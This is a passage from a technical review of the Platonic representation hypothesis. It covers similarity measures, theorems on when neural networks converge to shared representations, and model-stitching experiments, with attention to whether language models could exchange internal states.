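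Agreement stayed stable as the pool grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the items. At 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, which is a very broad category. Similarly, in the pool of one million, the rise in agreement with models' language skill disappeared for ten neighbours but came back for 1% of the pool.

A larger pool makes the test harder for any two models, so the result needs a control. Pairs of models with the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two different image encoders, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. The OpenLLaMA models are an easy comparison because they belong to one family, but the image encoders come from different families. The collapse in scores between text and image models is therefore not just a result of the harder test.

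Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 trend held for newer language models, using 55 models in all. When they measured language skill with tests of reasoning and knowledge, a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would have. The line kept some predictive value on two tests closer to plain text prediction, the measure Huh and colleagues had used. The study is limited because it did not pair the newer language models with a stronger kind of vision model, which might give a different result. Four sizes of DINOv2 all gave the same one.

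In these experiments, longer captions raised agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models. Missing detail in the captions therefore only partly explains why the score was just 0.16.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Their experiment with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, supports this less clearly than the enlarged pool does. Using RSA, which compares the order of distances, they found that agreement between text and images within a class was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For distances between class averages, it was about 84%, with scores of 0.79 for text and images and 0.94 for vision models. By this comparison, the models agree about as well on details as on categories.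 In another test, which fits the conclusion better, agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of each representation, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues could not tell which of these two differences explained their result. To separate the two, it adds a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

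The score compares two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length, and for n items it has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

In the earlier example, network A places six inputs at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and network B swaps the second and third pairs. A's tree has five links, each joining an input to the next one along the line. B's tree also has five links, but it shares only three with A's tree, the short ones within the pairs. The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, while CKA is only 0.25.

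You et al. computed both scores for 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, again with calibration. All pairs scored above chance on both measures, and the scores generally rose with model size. Pairs that ranked high on one score also ranked high on the other (rank correlation 0.968).

They then made both measures depend on distance, by giving each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

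where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, after each network's distances have a common scale. The smaller τ is, the more closely the lengths have to match. The table gives the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10%, and the average share of the original scores that remained.

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
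|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The drop to 5% or 6% is less dramatic than it looks, because at τ = 0.01 even a mismatch of a few per cent removes nearly all of a link's weight. Typical mismatches of 10% to 20% would be enough to explain the first two rows. The rise with model size also flattened as the distances had to match more closely, which is more informative than the drop. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart the items are.

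The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and all three shared links in the six-item example are of this type. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical comparison of these studies, found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links in the vision-language pairs it examined. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score at k = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

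### Real and apparent conflicts

Much of the disagreement arises because some tests are stricter than others. The same pair of models can pass a neighbour test and fail CKA, as the six-input example shows.

The results of Gröger and colleagues and of Koepke and colleagues are compatible for a similar reason. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the pool, and both teams found agreement at that scale, though they differ over whether to call it local. Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging the pool while keeping ten neighbours compares the models at shorter distances, so the fall to 0.008 comes at least partly from the finer comparison. Koepke and colleagues would accept this, because they think full convergence requires fine agreement too. Exchanging internal states usually requires it as well, because a message that reliably conveyed only "something about vehicles" would be less useful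 than a short sentence.

Researchers disagree about whether whole arrangements converge. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that they do, but Shi and colleagues traced part of that result to how the best match among layers was calibrated. The calibration compares the highest real score with the highest shuffled scores, which may come from different layers. Chance scores are highest in layers whose states spread over many directions, so one such layer anywhere in a large model raises the model's threshold, even when the layers that really match have a low chance level.

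In the LLaMA-1 family, this calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, so larger models appeared less similar to vision models. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend. This result does not justify relying on the raw scores, because searching over layers does require a correction. But whether whole arrangements converge remains open, and comparing layers chosen in advance seems the better way to find out.

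### Other kinds of models

Studies of other data show that neither hypothesis holds everywhere in the same form. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models of electrical brain activity on recordings of six people watching a television series. They rated each model by how well its embeddings predicted standard features of the recordings. Better models agreed more with models from other families, both on neighbours and in CKA. But when they were compared with language models given descriptions of the scenes, CKA agreement rose with quality while neighbour agreement did not rise consistently, the opposite of the Aristotelian pattern. One dataset from six people is too little to overturn the Aristotelian hypothesis, but the neighbour trend may be specific to images and captions.

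Architecture may also limit convergence. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, using the outputs of different frozen image encoders as input. During training, models with transformer encoders generally became more similar to a reference model, which also used a transformer encoder. The model with a ResNet encoder, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet-based model also had the worst results in four of the five environments. It could equally have differed because it was weak, since the original hypothesis predicts that weak models each differ in their own way.

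The role of competence is uncertain. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared in other models. Neither size nor performance explained which dimensions were universal, nor did architecture, objective or training data. Universal dimensions tended to reflect concepts and to be easier to interpret. These findings suggest that "more capable, therefore more alike" is too simple, though they don't directly contradict the result for 78 models, which concerned overall agreement.

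Some of the strongest recent support for the hypothesis comes from a relatively small model. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to match the embeddings of two views of the same thing. A text model of this kind with 109 million parameters agreed with two leading image encoders more closely than any language model in the comparison did, including models with up to 72 billion parameters. Training on two descriptions of the same scene reached the same agreement with 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction on the same texts. Text and image representations can therefore converge, but making ordinary language models larger appears to be a slow way to achieve this.

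### Two language models

Comparisons between two language models are the most relevant to AI systems that might exchange internal states instead of text. Language models take the same inputs, train on overlapping web text and mostly learn the same task, so they should agree with each other far more than a language model agrees with a vision model. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this expectation by giving six language models descriptions of ImageNet photographs. The models' rankings of the distances within each class correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

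*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) also found evidence that this agreement grows with size. It compared three families of models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer. Pythia models use attention, which can look up any earlier token, while Mamba and RWKV-4 models compress earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The nearest-neighbour score rose with size for all three pairs of families. Because all the models learned from the same text, the result shows that different architectures converge, but not necessarily that they converge on a representation of reality.

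Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to differ more in capability. Across 74 pairs from different families, the nearest-neighbour similarity score correlated at +0.48 with the gap in capability, and at +0.30 after accounting for model size. A probable reason is that a model's architecture determines how it can retrieve earlier information, even when two models arrange their inputs similarly.

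Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement on details than Koepke and colleagues did. They compared 16 models on sentences from the web, using a version of RSA that can give nearby sentences more weight. Over all pairs of sentences, the models' distance rankings correlated at about 0.53. The correlation fell to 0.31 when only the nearest 20% of sentences counted as neighbours, and to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%. Part of this drop is expected, because small disagreements matter more within a narrow range of distances.

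Several differences could explain the contrast with the correlations of 0.94 and above. Wu and Khosla used single sentences, while Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of images. Wu and Khosla's models also ranged from GPT-2 and encoder-only models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and the study compared the second-to-last layer, which may be more specific to each model's output. Two recent models might agree better in their middle layers, but this would need to be measured on the intended inputs.

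The low local agreement is compatible with the Aristotelian hypothesis because, as Wu and Khosla point out, the level of agreement doesn't determine how it changes. Models can agree more on the overall arrangement than on close neighbours, even if only their agreement on neighbours increases with capability.

Wu and Khosla also varied the sentences to see what the agreement between models depends on. Agreement was 0.48 for a mixed set of sentences, 0.50 for groups of paraphrases, and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. In another test, one model read the original sentences and the other read altered versions. Agreement fell most when the alteration changed logical scope, as between "not every student passed" and "every student failed to pass". This result is encouraging for latent communication because it suggests that the models share more than a response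 to the same words.

### Agreement in representation and in reasoning

Two models might still represent a problem alike but solve it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It mainly compared 14 models and used two larger ones as a check. For each model, the researchers found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and they treated this layer as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

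If this gap is real, early and middle layers are the better places to pass states between models. But the classifier marks the layer where correctness first becomes predictable, which may not be where the model forms its answer. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830. The scores themselves mean little, because they are raw values from about 200 problems per group, and unrelated random states with as many dimensions as the models' hidden states (thousands) would score above 0.9. The difference between them is more credible, because the two groups are of similar size and the nearest-neighbour score, which chance hardly affects here, was also higher on the failed problems (0.645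 against 0.584). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they did not test this explanation.

Untrained models pose the most serious challenge to the idea of learned convergence. With random weights, the models had an average CKA of 0.864 and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.592, which fell to 0.612 and 0.435 after training. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture and the inputs, which were problems from four benchmarks with formats that even an untrained network could probably distinguish. So a high score between two trained models is poor evidence that they learned the same thing. Strong trained models may still agree more than weak trained ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

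The researchers also tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its hidden states predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's states changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. This test is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that shared information plays little part in reasoning, because a model can solve a problem without estimating its own correctness. It may make little use of those directions while relying heavily on others that it shares.

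A more direct test is to put one model's state into another and see whether the second model uses it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Plato's Key* with 12 language models from eight families. They gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with a rotated and rescaled copy of another model's state at "France". In the median case, the answer changed to the other country's capital 41% of the time, compared with 55% when they used the model's own state for "France".

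Days later, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) presented this result as proof of the hypothesis. The result is strong evidence that separately trained language models can use each other's representations of simple facts, which no similarity score could have shown. But a median across models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters does not show that the success rate rises with capability. Models that learned from much of the same text could also pass this test without having converged on reality.

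## Working out from theory when networks should agree

We need an argument about how training works to tell whether two networks had to become alike or just happened to, because measurements of existing models can't show this. Researchers have proved several theorems on the question, but each covers either very simple networks or only the last layer of realistic ones.

### Three pressures towards agreement

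Huh and colleagues suggest that three features of modern training push networks towards the same representation. One is the number of tasks each network must perform. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on the ears, the fur or even the background. If it also has to judge breed, age and distance, fewer representations will work for every task. Predicting the next word of web text amounts to many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, facts or arithmetic.

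Another pressure toward agreement is size. If one representation is best for a given objective, small networks may each fall short of it differently, while larger ones are more likely to reach it. But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, so size alone could just as well make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third pressure, a preference for simple solutions that grows stronger with size. This preference may come from explicit measures such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, or from the training process itself.

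*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a theorem that supports the argument from many tasks. A network receives only noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates and must answer many yes-or-no questions about it. Each question is about which side of a particular flat boundary the point lies on. If there are at least D questions and their boundaries face in enough different directions, any network that gives the correct probability for every answer must also encode the best available estimate of the point. With common output functions, a linear function of the network's state gives that estimate, at least approximately.

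A probability of 0.5 means the estimate is on the boundary, and a probability of 0.99 means it is far to one side. Each probability therefore gives the estimate's distance from a boundary, and D such distances determine its position. The proof fails without noise, because every probability would then be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary the estimate is on. Two networks that meet the conditions must both encode the same estimate, though the rest of their states may differ.

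Simplicity is a less reliable pressure toward agreement. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyze deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. They show that ordinary training, which computes each update from a small random sample of the data, gives two such networks the same representation up to a rotation in every pair of layers, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most solutions with an equally low error lack this property, so it must come from the training process. Huh and colleagues had listed weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity that makes networks converge, but *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, also proves that weight decay leads to representations that are not universal.

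*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a world model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. A machine that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only two hidden states, but one with four can behave identically. For a broad class of behaviours, Cifuentes proves that the smallest linear machines with nearly the same behaviour also have nearly the same structure. Without such restrictions, machines with the same behaviour can have structures that don't match even approximately. The theorem would apply to language models only if training gave them something close to the smallest machine, which is an assumption.

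### An idealised world where agreement is exact

Huh and colleagues also derive what networks might be converging to. Their derivation is about contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. It has five steps:

1. The world is a series of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations from the same short stretch of time are a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall.
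2. The learner receives pairs of observations. A share p of them are real neighbours in time, which occur with probability P(a, b). In the others, the two observations are independent, so a given pair occurs with probability P(a)P(b).
3. By Bayes' rule, the correct log odds that a pair is real are log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].
4. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. The second term, c, is the same for every pair. The learner computes its log odds as the inner product of two embeddings, so a perfect learner has f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
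5. Suppose one learner sees photographs and another reads captions. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either, captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding photographs. The PMI is then the same for both learners.

The two learners' inner products can therefore differ only by a constant, which centring removes. Their linear CKA on the full set of events is 1, and a rotation turns one set of centred embeddings into the other.

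Step 5 fails if a view loses information or contains noise. Suppose a red ball, a blue ball and a dog each make up 10% of observations, so any two of them would form 1% of pairs by chance. Instead, the red ball and the dog form 4% of pairs, and the blue ball and the dog form 0.25%. The table gives the PMI for a perfect view, for captions that use "ball" for both colors, and for a faulty sensor that replaces half of its readings with random ones.

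| View | PMI of red ball and dog | PMI of blue ball and dog |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Captions that say only "ball" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half of the readings random | 0.56 | −0.21 |

No adapter could recover the colour of the ball from the captions, because the captions never contained it. Noise, by contrast, brings all values closer to zero but keeps their order, so two learners could agree on which things belong together but disagree on how strongly. Gröger and colleagues measured a similar pattern in real models, although this toy case does not show that noise caused it.

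Huh and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information two views share and the capacity of each model limit how far the models can agree.

The derivation also assumes that some set of embeddings can produce the required inner products exactly. Huh and colleagues prove this for a world that is "smooth enough", which requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance predicts and that all such pairs have almost equal PMI values. In a world of 1,000 events where all pairs occur at least half as often as chance predicts, these values can differ by at most about 0.008. The exact result therefore covers only a world with very little structure. However, the condition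 is sufficient but not necessary, and networks could still agree approximately without it.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data using colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours in three dimensions according to their PMI. The arrangement roughly matched both a standard map of human colour perception and arrangements based on language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. This suggests the idea works outside the idealised world, at least for a property as simple as colour.

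### Identical outputs imply a linear map

Most language models learn to predict the next token, not to recognise pairs. For them a different theorem applies, from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers any model that computes its probabilities in the usual softmax form,

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the output vector for token y. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit.

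Suppose models A and B give identical probabilities for every text and token. For any two tokens y and z, the ratio p(y | x) / p(z | x) is then the same in both models. The sum cancels out of the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g_A(y) − g_A(z))·f_A(x) = (g_B(y) − g_B(z))·f_B(x).

If the hidden states have M dimensions, one writes this equation for M different pairs of tokens and collects the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L_A and L_B. This gives L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x), and therefore

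f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ f_A(x).

The matrix in front of f_A(x) does not depend on the text, so a single linear map converts all of A's final states into B's. For example, with one dimension and two tokens, if the output vectors differ by 2 in A and by 5 in B, equal probabilities require 2f_A(x) = 5f_B(x), so B's state is always 0.4 times A's.

The last step works only if both matrices are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs whose difference vectors point in M independent directions. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. The two models must share a vocabulary and a width, but they can have different architectures.

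The linear map may stretch some directions and shrink others. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different nearest neighbours in their last layers and a low CKA between those layers. Their CCA is still exactly 1, because CCA ignores all invertible linear changes.

Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer was much more similar across the models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply, because the four models have different widths and do not give identical outputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* found low CKA in late layers, but this need not contradict the GPT-2 result, because SVCCA tolerates stretching much better than CKA does. In smaller experiments on images, linear similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

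Two language models that predicted the same text perfectly would give identical probabilities, so their final states would have to be linearly related. This is the closest result to a convergence theorem for language models. Real models predict imperfectly, so it matters whether the linear relation still roughly holds when their probabilities differ slightly.

### Nearly identical outputs do not

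Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give almost the same probabilities even when no linear map comes close to relating their internal states. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical and which ordinary training reduces.

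Nielsen and colleagues start with a classifier whose output vectors point in different directions, with each input's state closest to the vector for its correct label. The second model has the same vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order, and the states move with their labels. The cluster for "cat" may lie next to "dog" in the first model and next to "truck" in the second. Lengthening the output vectors pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 in both models without changing the states. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their states never rose above 0.001.

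The KL divergence hardly reflects the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose model A, given a photograph of a cat, assigns a probability of 0.999 to "cat", 0.0009 to "dog" and 0.0001 to "truck", while model B swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0018. But the ratio of the probability of "dog" to that of "truck" is nine in A and one ninth in B, and those ratios determine the states in Roeder and colleagues' proof.

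In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement between two classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. In one, the "truck" images lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. The models performed almost equally well, but the average canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models' outputs were not nearly identical (the KL divergence was about 1.1). The models also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which probably makes such rearrangements more common. In another experiment, wider networks had more similar outputs and internal states.

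A follow-up identifies a kind of closeness that does suffice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, centred so that each model's logits sum to zero, and count every label equally however unlikely it is. They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where d² is the average squared distance between the two models' logit vectors, M is the width, and μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their M main directions. The closer the logits, the more nearly linear the relation between the states has to be.

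A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only if no probability is too close to zero. If all probabilities are at least τ, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a d² of about 23,000, which makes the guarantee useless for language models.

The difference also appears when one network learns from another's outputs, the slow way of teaching that Hinton described. The student can learn the teacher's answers without acquiring compatible states. On an artificial task, students trained to match a teacher's probabilities and students trained to match its logits were equally accurate, at 99.9%, but their average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 when trained on probabilities and 0.999 when trained on logits. On images of birds, linear classifiers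 could barely recover attributes such as crest colour from the states of students trained on probabilities, although the teacher's states contained them.

### One picture from two different networks

The theorems about outputs concern only the last layer. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show how much networks with the same behaviour can differ in earlier layers. They used small networks that take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws one image. Each neuron's activations across all positions also form an image, which makes the whole computation visible.

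One of their networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same architecture random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two images look identical, but left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network, where the same neurons produce both halves of the face. The trained network has twelve layers of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

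Changing single weights in the bred network had orderly effects, such as opening the skull's mouth, while changing them in the trained network distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network's representation as fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected ways, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and might, for example, count apples by one mechanism and bricks by another.

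Kumar and colleagues tested whether the two networks might differ only by a rotation, like the networks with different coordinates in the first section. They displayed the trained network's activations along their main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained.

This is good evidence that behaviour does not determine internal organisation, but it applies less to two language models. The skull networks came from very different search processes, whereas developers train nearly all language models in similar ways. The pressure of learning many tasks is also supposed to produce agreement, and a network that draws one picture faces little of it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through mathematical analysis of two-layer linear networks. Such networks can compute the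 same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. But a network that must also withstand noise in its weights has much less freedom and has to use a representation specific to its task. The demands of training may therefore do more to make networks alike than the function they end up computing.

### Agreement with each other and with reality

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they represent reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and activate wrongly for the horse, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Its correlation with the inputs fits both descriptions, and finding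 the same state in a second network does not show which is correct.

Landau and Keren propose looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for. Researchers can find this out by changing a state and observing the effect, but not from a similarity score. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that Fodor's problem has practical consequences. This is less convincing, because chance similarity is a different problem, and the agreement on neighbours that remains after calibration is just as open to Fodor's problem.

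Shared structure may also have more local causes. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained networks arrange things alike but reject the Platonic conclusion. The common structure could come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. *Reality and Practice* points out that Huh and colleagues derive a statistic about which things occur together and add the Platonic interpretation to it. It proposes that networks converge on how people use words and images, which changes over time.

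The mathematics supports these critics. PMI depends on how often things appear together in the data, so if people photograph umbrellas mostly in the rain, every network will learn to associate the two, however often umbrellas sit dry in a cupboard. These objections don't refute the more modest claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data, and exchanging states would require only that. Two models with the same misconception could exchange it without loss, so their agreement would be poor evidence that it is true.

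### When a linear map should be enough

The clearest theoretical prediction about exchanging internal states concerns the final layer. If two language models share a vocabulary and a width, and their logits nearly agree across the whole vocabulary, a linear map should convert one model's final states into the other's with little error. If their outputs are identical, one can calculate the map from the two sets of output vectors, without running either model on any text. Neither equal benchmark scores nor agreement on the most likely token is enough to expect such a map.

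But exchanging states at this layer would also achieve the least. Under the diversity condition, you can calculate the final state from the next-token probabilities, so the state contains no information about the text that those probabilities lack. The sender could transmit the probabilities instead.

The intermediate results that make latent communication attractive are in the middle layers and the KV cache, where none of these theorems guarantees a linear map for realistic language models. Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem. Linear maps often work in practice anyway, and the theorem about many tasks may explain why. If two models both have to track the same quantity, each may encode it in a form that a linear formula can read. But if Kumar and colleagues are right about large models, an adapter fitted on texts about counting apples could fail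 on texts about counting bricks.

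## Joining two networks with a trained layer

No theorem settles whether the middle layers of one realistic network can feed those of another, but researchers can find out by stitching the two networks together. They cut network A after layer k and network B before layer m, then keep the early part of A and the late part of B. Between the two parts they put a small new layer, S, which converts A's states into a form that B's layers can use. For an input x, the joined network computes

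F(x) = B≥m(S(A≤k(x))),

where A≤k stands for the first k layers of A, and B≥m for layer m of B and everything after it. Both parts stay frozen, so training changes only S.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the joined network's error minus B's original error. If B alone misclassifies 5% of test images and the joined network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty in percentage points is easier to interpret than a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8. A's states may work in B even if B's do not work in A, so the result can depend on the direction tested.

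### Where to cut, and what the new layer may do

If A and B have the same design, researchers usually cut both at the same depth. Cuts near either end reveal little. After one or two layers, A has hardly changed the input, and Bansal and colleagues found a low penalty there even when A was untrained. If only B's final linear classifier remains after the cut, S and that classifier together form a new linear classifier on A's states, so success depends on A and provides almost no evidence about B.

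S must also be flexible enough to undo harmless differences, such as the order of neurons, but not so powerful that it can solve the task by itself. The usual compromise is an affine map, which is a matrix plus a fixed offset. Image networks hold a vector for each position in a grid, and S applies the same matrix at every position, so it cannot move information across the picture. In a transformer, S applies the same matrix to every token. When Bansal and colleagues let S combine neighbouring positions, in windows up to nine positions wide, the results hardly changed. But retraining all of B's late layers gave so much freedom that the test could no longer distinguish a trained A from an untrained one.

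The choice that has caused most trouble is what to train S on. In task training, S learns to make the joined network give the correct answers, or the answers B would give. In state matching, S learns to reproduce the state that B itself would have had for the same input, by minimising

‖S(A≤k(x)) − B<m(x)‖²

over many inputs, where B<m(x) is B's state just before the cut. For an affine S this is an ordinary least-squares problem. It needs no labels, and B's late layers play no part in it.

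### The first experiments

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, with image networks. Their joined networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals, and early layers could be exchangeable even when the two networks had learned different tasks. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that some early layers from a network trained on photographs of places worked in AlexNet, an object-recognition network. Early layers apparently compute features useful for most pictures, while late layers depend more on the task.

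Bansal and colleagues used task training to extend the method to networks that differed in many ways. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Networks of the same design with different random starting weights could be joined at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. The same was true of networks trained on separate sets of photographs. On the larger ImageNet collection, they joined networks trained with labels to networks that had learned their features from unlabelled pictures, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a smaller version of that comparison, the penalty stayed within 3 points while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

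Coarse or partly random labels did surprisingly little damage to early layers. One sender had learned only to separate animals from objects, and another had trained with half of its labels random. In both cases, the first half of the sender's layers worked as well in a normally trained receiver as the receiver's own. Only a sender trained entirely on random labels failed this test. States from a network trained on 25,000 photographs even raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and wider networks improved narrower ones but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn similar internal representations, and that more data or more neurons produce better versions of them.

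*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the two ways of training S. With task training, joined ResNet-20 networks came close to B's accuracy at most layers and retained 80% of it at the worst cut, after the first layer. State matching did fairly well at many layers, but it was clearly worse overall, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

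One reason is that least squares gives the most weight to the directions in which B's states vary most, and B may not rely on those directions. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited S to 4, 8 or 16 directions, task training found more useful directions than state matching did.

Csiszárik and colleagues also found that as task training raised the joined network's accuracy, the CKA between S's output and B's own states tended to fall. They then joined a network to itself, starting with an S that changed nothing, and trained S to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. They presented this as a warning about similarity scores, but it is equally a warning about stitching, because B gave correct answers from states unlike its own.

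### Layers that should not have matched

Bansal and colleagues had joined only layers at corresponding depths. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also joined layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each with an accuracy above 90%. For all 256 ordered pairs, including each network paired with itself, they joined every block of the first network to every block of the second. They expected high accuracy only where the two depths roughly corresponded.

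Accuracy was near 90% whenever the cut in A was at the same relative depth as the cut in B or deeper, regardless of the distance between them. States from near the end of A worked even near the beginning of B, where B would normally process edges and textures. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so S was not simply solving the task from whatever it received.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers might retain far more detail about the picture than researchers usually assume, or S might be producing states that resemble nothing B normally computes but still lead to the right answer, which they called hacking. They measured how far S's output lay from B's own states. The distances were usually larger after task training than after state matching, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, and they left the question open.

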